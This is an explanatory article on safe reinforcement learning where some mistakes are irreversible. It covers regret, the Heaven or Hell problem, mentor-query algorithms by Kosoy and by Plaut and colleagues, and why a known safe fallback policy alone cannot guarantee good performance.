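# Learning from a known safe fallback policy instead of a mentor

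## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, works out how to act by trial and error. It tries an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior. This works well in games and simulators, where a mistake wastes only time, but badly where a single wrong action can do permanent damage. A surgical robot, for example, cannot learn which arteries to avoid by cutting them. Some theorists have tried to protect learners in such settings by giving them a mentor, an outside expert whom the learner can ask what to do. Others give the learner a fallback policy, a way of behaving that it has from the start, that it can use at any time without asking anyone, and that its designers assume is safe. A warehouse robot that can always stop and stand still has a fallback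 policy, provided that standing still is harmless there.

### States, actions and policies

The usual model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it with five parts: a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions; a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1; and a discount factor γ below 1. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

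A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value in a state s is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

Some authors drop the discount and look at the average reward per step over a very long run, which suits systems that never stop.

A cleaning robot works on the upper floor of a house. Its states are its positions, its actions are the four directions, and it earns a reward for every dirty tile it reaches. The robot doesn't know the transition kernel at first and has to infer it from its own moves. A staircase at the edge of the floor leads down to a position with nothing to clean and no way back up. That position is a trap, which is a state from which the robot can never regain the reward that was available earlier. Going down the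 stairs is a catastrophe, which is an error that no later good behaviour can make up for.

### Regret

Theorists judge a learner by comparing it with a reference policy. Regret after T steps is the reward the reference policy would have earned in those steps minus the reward the learner earned.

Suppose the reference policy earns 0.9 per step. One learner earns 0.6 per step and never improves. It loses 0.3 per step, so its regret grows linearly, reaching 30 after 100 steps and 3,000 after 10,000. A better learner has a regret of 2√T after T steps, which is 20 after 100 steps, 200 after 10,000 and 2,000 after a million. Its average loss per step falls from 0.2 to 0.02 to 0.002. Regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss goes to zero, is called sublinear, and most theorists treat it as the criterion for successful learning.

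Suppose the cleaning robot falls into a trap by rolling down the stairs at step 50, when the reference policy would have stayed upstairs. The robot then loses 0.9 on every later step, so its regret grows linearly however well it drives around the cellar.

### Heaven or Hell

The smallest example of the difficulty is the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). An agent starts in a state with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, and it cannot undo its choice.

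Wang and Si (2026) prove in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here. Their proof uses two possible worlds. In world 1, the first action leads to Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the second leads to Hell, which gives 0. In world 2, the two actions are swapped. The start state gives no reward. Any algorithm takes the first action with some probability p, so its expected total reward over T steps is p(T − 1) in world 1 and (1 − p)(T − 1) in world 2. An agent that knew which world it was in would average 1 per step in the long run. The learner's regret per step therefore tends to 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

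The best the agent can do is toss a fair coin, and it can then expect to lose about 500 units of reward in 1,000 steps. Nothing it does later in the run changes this, because the algorithm fixes p before the agent has observed anything. Wang and Si attribute the failure to the agent visiting the start state only once. After one step it can tell exactly which world it is in, but by then it is too late to use that information. More data or computing power would not help. Only something the agent has before its first move, or can get from outside, could help.

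Real choices are rarely so symmetrical, and every remedy below uses some asymmetry. But an agent still faces the dilemma whenever it has an untried action and no evidence about it. As Plaut and colleagues put it, the action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

### How standard theory makes errors recoverable

Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theoretical work on sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. This assumption takes several forms.

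The simplest remedy is a reset, which returns the agent to the start after each fixed-length episode. The Heaven or Hell problem then becomes easy because an agent that lands in Hell can take the other action in every later episode. With episodes of 100 steps, the agent loses 99 units of reward from its one wrong guess, however many episodes follow.

Other authors assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. They often call such environments communicating or ergodic, though the exact conditions vary. Wang and Si use a looser version, weak communication. It requires a core of states that are all reachable from one another, and the agent must eventually leave any other state for good, whatever it does. They show that policies with sublinear regret exist under this condition. Heaven or Hell violates it, because no policy leads out of Hell.

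In a bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among actions, and its choices do not change its future situation. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, one bad choice lowers the total reward by at most 1, so the agent can safely try every action. Liaw and Plaut allow arbitrarily negative rewards, so a single action can ruin the total even though the environment contains no trap.

Finally, regret can be defined to ignore past errors, by comparing the learner with what the reference policy would collect from the learner's current state instead of from the beginning. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, since every action there gives the same reward. Plaut and colleagues reject this measure. They run the mentor and the learner separately from the same start, and if the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement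 Learning* (2021) describes the weakness of measuring regret from the current state as well known, and counts it among the reasons theorists usually assume ergodic environments. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) already separates irreversible actions from those that bring only a temporary loss, meaning one that is short compared with the length of the run.

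Resets, reachability and bounded losses are assumptions about the environment, and they sometimes hold. A simulator, for example, can be reset. Forgiving past errors, by contrast, changes only how performance is measured, so a robot that has fallen into a cellar is still there. The assumptions are dangerous because they give an algorithm no basis for treating an unknown staircase differently from an unknown corridor. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes it as well known that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps in environments that have them.

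### Optimal behaviour in the limit

Sublinear regret may be too strong a requirement. A natural alternative is to require only that the agent eventually behave optimally, with no penalty for its past actions. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives an early version of this idea, a "self-optimizing" policy whose average value converges to the optimum in every environment of a given class. Such a policy exists for the class of ergodic MDPs, but not for every class.

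Cohen and colleagues use a related notion, asymptotic optimality, from Lattimore and Hutter. Their environments are much more general than MDPs. The next observation and reward may depend on the entire history in any computable way, and the environment never restarts. V* is the value that the best policy could still achieve after the history so far, and V^π is the value of the agent's own policy after the same history. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V^π goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero on average over time, which allows the agent to keep trying inferior actions as long as it does so more and more rarely.

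Both values start from the agent's actual history, so this standard does not penalize past mistakes. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets it automatically, because nothing better is available in the trap. The main theorem of the paper nevertheless shows that the standard is incompatible with caution.

The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, the maximum. Under this assumption, called "No Heaven", the environment may give the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly the maximum all the time. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either bring the event about or lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means that after some point it never again meets a recognisable, recurring opportunity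 to destroy itself with more than negligible probability. For an agent in the open world, that would be a drastic loss of ability, like being confined to a padded cell.

The proof uses a lemma called "Try Everything". Under this lemma, the agent must take every computable course of action, say ten particular steps in a row, infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Suppose instead that it takes one such course only finitely often, say seven times. A second environment could match the true one exactly until the eighth attempt, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the eighth attempt, so its history is the same in both environments. But in the second environment the best policy has a value of 1 whenever the eighth attempt is within reach, while the agent's value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The agent is then not asymptotically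 optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument rules out stopping after any other finite number of attempts.

If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one percent, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 0.004 percent. The paper proves a similar but slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

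A small experiment in the paper fits the theory. Three asymptotically optimal agents started in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell was a trap with probability 0.2. Falling into a trap gave a reward of −30 on every later step. Over 20 runs, these agents explored until they fell into a trap, and a fourth agent that left its exploration to a mentor outperformed them.

The theorem applies to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. It doesn't apply if the designer can rule out some environments beforehand, or if the agent gives up the guarantee. The paper gives an example of an agent without the guarantee, which uses Bayesian probabilities to choose between two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability ½ to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second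 action once at the outset is worthwhile (an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5). After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the reward would have changed at step 500, the agent never finds out, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff in a dangerous environment. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, conclude that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some outside guidance.

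### Three remedies and four yardsticks

Researchers have supplied the missing information in three main ways. The first is for the designer to tell the agent in advance which actions are forbidden in which states. This removes the problem, but it also removes the need to learn what is dangerous, and designers often lack such a list. The second is to use a mentor, who needs to answer only one question in Heaven or Hell. The third is to use the fallback policy. If there are only two actions and the fallback avoids Hell, it leads to Heaven, which solves the problem. With more actions, the learner knows one safe action from the fallback but learns nothing about the others.

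The reasons for doing without a mentor are mostly practical. Liaw and Plaut point out that a capable mentor can be costly, and that giving each system its own human supervisor may become impossible as more systems are deployed. They add that an agent may have to behave safely on its own until help arrives. Plaut and colleagues, whose own algorithm depends on a mentor, also list learning without one as a problem for future work.

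What a learner can achieve with any of these aids depends heavily on which policy its regret is measured against. The four common choices are the fallback policy, the mentor, the best policy that respects a given constraint, and the best policy overall.

| Reference policy | Its reward per step | The learner's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy | 0.50 | −180 |
| Mentor | 0.70 | 20 |
| Best policy within the constraint | 0.80 | 120 |
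| Best policy of all | 0.90 | 220 |

The same behaviour is a clear success in the top row and a considerable failure in the bottom row. The order of the rows can change because a mentor may be anything from mediocre to optimal, and the best policy may break the constraint.

The choice of comparison policy also determines how useful a regret guarantee is. A learner can have zero regret against its fallback policy by running it forever, but it then learns nothing. Cohen and colleagues likewise note that an agent can trivially match a mentor by always deferring to it. Heaven or Hell shows that a learner with no help cannot guarantee sublinear regret against the best policy overall. To compete with the best policy within a constraint, the learner has to discover which untried actions are permitted and find the good ones among them without breaking the constraint.

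## What a mentor gives the learner

In Heaven or Hell, the learner needs to ask the mentor only one question. In a longer run, it would have to ask at every step unless it could infer from earlier answers what the mentor would do now. Results on mentors therefore usually bound both the regret and the number of queries. If both are sublinear, the learner performs well and needs help less and less often.

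### The sane advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved such bounds for a single run without resets, in environments that may contain traps. At each step the learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor (Kosoy's term is "advisor") acts instead, with the same effect as if the learner had taken that action. The learner sees the mentor's action and its result.

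Kosoy's definition of an acceptable mentor uses two grades of action, safe and optimal. Q(s, a, γ) is the discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, when the agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. The factor 1 − γ keeps Q between 0 and 1, so that it resembles an average reward per step. As γ approaches 1, a delay of a few steps stops mattering, and Q approaches a limit Q⁰(s, a). An action is safe if no other action in that state has a higher Q⁰. For the cleaning robot, taking a detour through an empty corridor is safe, but taking the cellar stairs is not. An action is optimal if it meets the stricter condition of maximising Q(s, a, γ) for every γ close enough to 1. The detour is not optimal because it wastes time.

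A mentor is ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

1. The mentor takes only safe actions.
2. The mentor takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

A sane mentor can be quite bad at the job. For example, someone who wanders around the upper floor at random but never takes the stairs qualifies if ε is small enough. Kosoy introduced the idea in an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, to replace the much stronger assumption that the optimal action is always the mentor's most likely one.

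### When to act and when to delegate

The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses and a known reward for each state. Each hypothesis combines a transition kernel with a policy that the mentor might be following, and the mentor must be ε-sane for that kernel. The true combination has to be on the list. The learner gives all hypotheses equal probability at first and then proceeds as follows:

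1. It divides time into intervals of m steps. At the start of each interval it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. At each step it checks the action that this policy recommends. If the mentor would take that action with positive probability under every surviving hypothesis, the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
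3. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when there is none.

The check works because a sane mentor never takes an unsafe action, so any action the mentor might take under the true hypothesis is safe. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it requires that the mentor might take the action under every remaining hypothesis.

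Suppose a robot stands on a landing between two doors. One leads to a dirty room, where the robot earns 1 and then returns to the landing on the next step. The other leads to a cellar, which it can never leave. The robot can also wait, and it earns nothing on the landing or in the cellar. Under hypothesis A, which is true in this example, the dirty room is to the west, and on the landing the mentor either goes west or waits, with probability ½ each. Hypothesis B swaps east and west, so the dirty room is to the east and the mentor either goes east or waits, with the same probabilities.

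If the robot draws hypothesis B, it plans to go east, but it delegates because the mentor would never go east under A. If it draws A, it plans to go west, but it also delegates because the mentor would never go west under B. Drawing the wrong hypothesis therefore leads to nothing worse than a query. Half the time the mentor waits, and the robot learns nothing because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses. The other half of the time the mentor goes west, which rules out B. The robot needs two queries on average, and the chance that it is still unsure after ten is 1 in 1,024.

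### How the learner overtakes its mentor

Once the robot has ruled out B, it goes west whenever it is on the landing and earns 1 on every second step. The mentor, who keeps hesitating on the landing, would earn 1 on an average of only one step in three.

Kosoy makes the same point with a bandit problem in which every action is safe. A mentor who picks actions at random is then ε-sane for any ε below one divided by the number of actions. If one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the random mentor averages 0.1 per step, so a learner that always delegated would get 0.9 less per step than the best policy. Kosoy's learner uses the mentor only to find out what is safe and does its own planning, so its regret per step goes to zero even against the best policy.

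This requires the second condition on the mentor. If the mentor never took the best action in some state, that action would fail the check under the true hypothesis, and the learner could not use it while that hypothesis remained under consideration.

Averaged over the N hypotheses, the learner's normalised regret is at most a constant times

ηN + t/m + √((1 − γ) m ln N / η) + ((1 − γ) m ln N / η²)(1/ε + |A|),

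where |A| is the number of actions and t measures how costly a mistake can be when it is not fatal. The first term covers the danger that the learner discards the true hypothesis. The second covers the cost of ending an interval in a badly placed state. The third comes from following wrong hypotheses, and the fourth from delegating. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4).

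A learner with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10,000 steps if γ is 0.9999. Ignoring constants, the bound on regret is then 0.1 per step, or 1,000 in total, and the learner delegates about 10 times with high probability. With a horizon of 100 million steps, the figures are 0.01 per step, 1 million in total, and 100 delegations.

Delegations are rare because each one is informative. When the learner delegates over a recommended action, the mentor has a probability above ε of taking that action under the hypothesis the learner is following, but zero probability under other hypotheses whose combined probability is at least η. The mentor's choice therefore provides, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The learner's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε).

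This protection can fail. With probability at most η(N − 1), the learner discards the true hypothesis after a run of misleading observations, and it may then enter a trap. A lower η reduces this risk but increases the number of queries.

The finite list of hypotheses is the most restrictive assumption. Kosoy's worst-case bound on regret contains a factor of N^(3/2) (ln N)^(1/4), so the bound grows by a factor of about 1,300 when the list grows from 10 hypotheses to 1,000. An environment with a hundred unknown yes-or-no features has about 10^30 possible versions. The sets of states and actions must also be finite, and the designer must fix the discount factor in advance because η and m depend on it.

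The mentor's perfect safety record is a strong assumption too. In the earlier post, Kosoy calls it unrealistic for humans and says it makes the model unsuitable for using AI to mitigate catastrophes, since the mentor must already be able to avoid all of them. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not mitigate alone, but this variant needs different assumptions about the mentor.

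### Similar situations instead of a list of hypotheses

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses neither the finite list nor the Bayesian calculation. It first sets rewards aside and considers only survival. At each of T steps, the learner receives an input x and either picks an action or queries the mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step if the learner takes action y, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps.

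Sublinear regret is too weak a goal under this objective because small risks add up. Suppose the risk per step in a run of T steps is 1/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. In a run of 10,000 steps, the risk is 1 percent per step, and the learner has practically no chance of surviving to the end. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require total regret to go to zero as T grows, where regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the learner's. In the later conference version, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) subtract the logarithms of the two chances instead.

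The mentor may be imperfect, but the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. The learner never observes payoffs, since in reality one sees whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. It gets all its information from querying the mentor, and it needs some assumption about how inputs resemble each other to apply that information to new inputs.

The assumption is called local generalization. If the mentor's policy is π^m, there must be a number L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

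|μ(x, π^m(x)) − μ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The first payoff is what the learner gets on input x by doing what the mentor would do there, and the second is what it gets, still on x, by copying what the mentor did on x′. If L is 0.5 and the two inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the action from x′ adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

Whether this holds depends on how the inputs are represented. In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so the same decision suits both. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable representation would have to place the two spots far apart. The learner does not need to know L or the representation, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from the nearest relevant input it has asked about.

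Some such assumption is necessary because, without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, and the learner would have to predict the mentor without error.

### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of queries is sublinear, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This means the learner is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

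In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The proof divides the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the boundaries, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The learner therefore learns nothing about the other sections from a query in one.

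The value of f has to be much larger than the number of queries, so that the learner has no information about most sections and can only guess there. It also has to be much smaller than T, so that the small risks add up. The proof sets f to the geometric mean of T and the number of queries. With a million steps and 1,000 queries, f is about 31,600. If L is 1, a wrong action then carries an average risk of about 8 in a million, but the learner makes nearly half a million wrong choices, so its chance of surviving the run is about 2 percent. With 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, that chance falls to about 4 in a million.

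The mentor's policy in this construction is an arbitrary pattern of thousands of independent choices, so no learner could extrapolate it from a small sample. The positive result excludes such patterns by assuming that the learner knows a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that this class is simple in one of two standard senses.

The VC dimension is one measure of a policy class's simplicity. For two actions, it is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign the actions in every possible combination. Policies that take one action below some cutoff and the other action above it have a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension suffices if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose the inputs exactly, the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many wrong predictions the adversary can force. This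 condition is stricter, and the cutoff policies do not meet it.

The first of the algorithm's two parts is a version of Hedge, a standard method for learning from a group of predictors. It assigns a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. At randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. At other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and considers its proposed action.

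The second part is a check for unfamiliar inputs. The learner looks for the nearest earlier input on which it asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is too far from the current one, the learner asks for help. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the check limits the harm each one can do. For a run of T steps with n-dimensional inputs, the total regret, which is the added risk over the whole run, shrinks toward zero roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of queries grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps with a query also goes to zero as T grows. In one dimension, a run of a million steps gives a total regret of about 0.01 and about 100,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms.

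### From survival to reward

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may earn no reward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an algorithm could also collect a high reward in a single run with irreversible actions, using a sublinear number of queries. Plaut and colleagues proved that one can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the paper with the Heaven or Hell problem. Their environments are MDPs with infinitely many states, so the learner may never see the same state twice. The proof again assumes a simple policy class and applies local generalization to the transition kernel, which means that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state must lead to almost the same distribution over next states.

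The proof chains three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

The starting point is an ordinary prediction problem in which the learner is told the mentor's action after every step and no mistake is catastrophic. Under the smoothness condition, known algorithms make at most on the order of d log T mistakes in T steps for a class of VC dimension d. The first reduction removes most of the feedback. The learner queries the mentor at random, k times on average, and runs the known algorithm only on the steps where it queried. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by about T/k.

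In the second reduction, mistakes can be catastrophic. The learner adds the check for unfamiliar inputs, with a distance threshold δ. Each mistake then adds at most Lδ to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most Lδ times the number of mistakes. The check needs up to about 1/δ^n extra queries, because the learner may have to cover an n-dimensional space with examples.

The third reduction extends the result to reward without changing the algorithm. The learner never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the bound from the second reduction holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore let the payoffs stand for transition probabilities. The bound then shows that the learner's distribution of states is almost the same as the mentor's would have been from the same start. A single early divergence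 may still lower the reward for the rest of the run, so they multiply the bound by T + 1 to get the regret in reward.

For one dimension and a million steps, again without constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 31,600 random queries and uses a distance threshold of 0.001. It departs from the mentor's action about 32 times, which adds about 0.03 to the total risk. Multiplying that added risk by a million steps gives a regret of about 31,600 units of reward, or 3 percent of the maximum.

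In general, both the regret and the number of queries grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is sublinear for every n but nearly linear when n is large.

| Dimensions | Growth of queries | Share of steps with a query, T = 1 million | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10^4 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10^6 |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 32% | 10^12 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10^22 |

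Each extra dimension multiplies the run length in the last column by 100. Ten dimensions is very few for a robot with a camera, so the theorem shows that such learning is possible in principle but doesn't provide a practical method. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for use. It assumes perfect distance measurements, which amount to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, and nobody has built one. Finding the set of policies that approximates the class also takes a lot of computation. They expect a data set collected before the run could considerably reduce the number of queries, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

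The guarantee is also weaker than Kosoy's in one respect, because it measures regret against the mentor. The algorithm doesn't use rewards, so it can't discover that another policy would earn more. In return, the mentor can be any policy in the class, including one that never takes the best action. But if the mentor enters a trap, the learner may follow without incurring any regret.

### What a query supplies

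In all three results, the learner can query the mentor for new information about which action to take in its current state, without having to try an unknown action. In the first two, that action is safe as long as the mentor is. The learner can also ask when the information matters, before it commits to an action.

How much the learner can infer from a mentor's answer depends on the other assumptions. Kosoy's learner can eliminate a hypothesis after a single action by the mentor, and so determine what is safe in distant states that nobody has visited. This requires a finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth. In the algorithms of Plaut and his coauthors, an answer helps the learner identify the mentor's policy everywhere, but it justifies taking an action only on nearby inputs. The number of queries therefore depends exponentially on the dimension.

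The mentor must also stay available. Kosoy's learner does not need to query the mentor again once the surviving hypotheses agree on what is safe. But the algorithm for infinite state spaces keeps querying at random with the same probability until the last step, and an unfamiliar state can trigger a query at any time.

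## Why a known safe policy is not enough by itself

Unlike a mentor, a fallback policy gives the learner no evidence about actions it has not tried, and the learner can lose a constant share of the available reward as a result.

### The one-way door

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step for cleaning a corridor, and its fallback policy is to stay there and keep cleaning. The corridor has a door that locks behind anyone who goes through it. In the good world, the door leads to a hall where the robot would get 1 per step forever. In the bad world, it leads to a cellar where the robot would get nothing. The robot has never been through the door, and the corridor looks the same in both worlds.

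Let N be the average number of steps, out of T, that the robot spends beyond the door. N depends on how likely the robot is to go through and how early. N is the same in both worlds because the robot observes no difference between them until it has gone through.

In the good world, the best policy goes through at once and earns T. The robot earns N + 0.5(T − N), so its regret is 0.5(T − N). In the bad world, the best policy stays in the corridor and earns 0.5T. The robot earns 0.5(T − N), so its regret is 0.5N. The two regrets add up to T/2 for any N, so at least one is T/4 or more.

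In a run of 1,000 steps, the robot therefore loses at least 250 units of reward in one of the two worlds. A robot that tosses a coin at the start has an expected loss of 250 in both worlds, as does one that cleans the corridor for 500 steps and then goes through the door. Waiting does not help, because the corridor provides no evidence about the door. The worst-case loss is half that in Heaven or Hell, but it still grows linearly with the number of steps. Liaw and Plaut prove a similar result for a learner that can always abstain but sees only unfamiliar inputs.

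If the robot stays in the corridor forever, it has no regret relative to the fallback policy, but in the good world it loses 500 units and never finds out.

A maze experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows how a learner can get stuck like this. An agent on a 15-by-15 grid could try to reach a goal or take a fallback with a fixed reward. When the fallback reward was 0.1, the agent stopped using the fallback and made many errors. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, the agent still reached the goal sometimes but stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or more, it soon always took the fallback.

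Now suppose the robot in the corridor also has a mentor who knows what is behind the door. Each time the robot asks, the mentor goes through the door with probability 0.1 if that is safe, and never if it isn't. When the mentor doesn't go through, the mentor cleans the corridor. The robot asks up to 44 times and stays in the corridor for good if the mentor never goes through. In the good world, the chance that the mentor stays in the corridor all 44 times is 0.9^44, or just under 1 percent. Over 1,000 steps, the robot's expected regret is about 9 in the good world and zero in the bad one.

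For longer runs, the number of queries only has to grow with the logarithm of T. With 132 queries in a run of a million steps, the expected regret is still below 5.

The queries work because the mentor's behaviour depends on which world is real. The fallback stays in the corridor in both worlds, so no matter how long the robot runs it, the robot learns nothing about the door.

### Five assumptions that fill the gap

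A learner without a mentor has to get evidence about untried actions in some other way, usually by trying them under conditions that limit the damage. Algorithms mainly rely on five assumptions to do this, and most combine several of them.

A safety margin is the known amount by which the fallback is below the permitted cost or above the required reward. Suppose the expected cost of a run must not exceed 10, the fallback costs 4, and the worst possible policy costs 100. The learner can then run an untested policy with probability 1/16 and the fallback otherwise, since 15/16 × 4 + 1/16 × 100 = 10. Without a margin, that probability would be zero. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the learner compares options in pairs, and each round with the fallback adds at least a minimum credit that the learner can later use for exploration. The limit in such schemes usually applies to an average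 or a running total, so a margin keeps bad outcomes rare or small enough to stay within the limit but does not rule them out.

A bound on the harm per step supplies a figure like the 100 in that calculation. If the harm could be arbitrarily large, no probability above zero would be small enough. Liaw and Plaut observe that algorithms with a fallback generally rely on both a known margin and bounded harm. But a bound on each step is not enough when harm persists. The robot in the corridor never loses more than 0.5 in any step, yet it can lose 500 in total by going through the door. Suppose its designers accept an expected reward of 0.4 per step. The robot can then go through the door at the start with probability 0.2, but in the good world it still loses 0.4 per step on average.

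Resets limit how long the harm lasts, as they do in Heaven or Hell. With a reset every 100 steps, the robot would lose at most 50 units by trying the door. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove sublinear regret for a learner with a safe fallback, bounded costs and resets. They name learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

The fallback must also be safe from every state in which the learner may call on it. Pulling over is safe for a car at 30 kilometres an hour, but perhaps not at 150 in the outside lane, and a learner that experiments with speed may end up there. Wendl and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the fallback's expected future cost in all states, not only at the start. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback that provably brings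 a system to a goal region and keeps it there. The method can switch at any step, so the fallback has to succeed from wherever the learned policy leaves the system. Malaniya and colleagues point out that the method does not prevent constraint violations on the way to the goal.

A learner can use similarity between situations to apply evidence about one action to another. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that without some regularity in the costs, an agent cannot infer whether a decision is safe. Local generalization is one such regularity. Liaw and Plaut use a similar one that needs no mentor, in which the reward for acting changes at a bounded rate as inputs move apart. This would not help the robot in the corridor, because it has never done anything similar to going through the door.

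Ebtekar and Cohen rely on a set of trusted policies in fully general environments, where neither resets nor similarity is available. Their guarantees are therefore modest. The learner becomes competitive with the best of these policies, and its own planner avoids being the first to take certain kinds of action that can be described simply.

| Family of methods | What the fallback must do | What else the methods assume |
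|---|---|---|
| Exploring within a safety margin | Stay within the limit by a known amount | Bounded harm per step, and usually resets if actions change the state |
| Exploring only where return is possible | Keep the learner safe in a known set of starting states | Similarity between states, and in some cases known transitions |
| Switching to the fallback in mid-run | Be safe from every state where the switch may happen | A monitor, model or cost estimate that triggers the switch in time |
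| Emergency stop (Wachi and colleagues) | Return the agent to the start from any state in one step | Similarity, and a margin for the best policy |
| Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs (Liaw and Plaut) | Be harmless on every input | Similarity between inputs |
| Trusted policies (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Include at least one policy worth matching, and avoid the kinds of action that matter | Neither resets nor similarity |

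### A random fallback that the learner can read

A fallback that acts at random can give the learner the information it is missing. Kosoy's learner has to delegate because it doesn't know which actions the mentor might take. Suppose the designer replaces the mentor with a random fallback, and the learner can look up the probability of each action in every state. Suppose also that the fallback is sane in Kosoy's sense, so it never takes an action that lowers the attainable long-run value, and in every state it takes some optimal action with a probability above ε. Kosoy does not discuss this case, but the definitions imply that the learner can reach optimal behaviour in the limit without any queries.

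In each state, the actions that the known policy takes with positive probability are all safe, and at least one is optimal. The learner can identify these actions without taking a step, so it only has to find the best policy that uses no others. That policy is as good as the best policy overall if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

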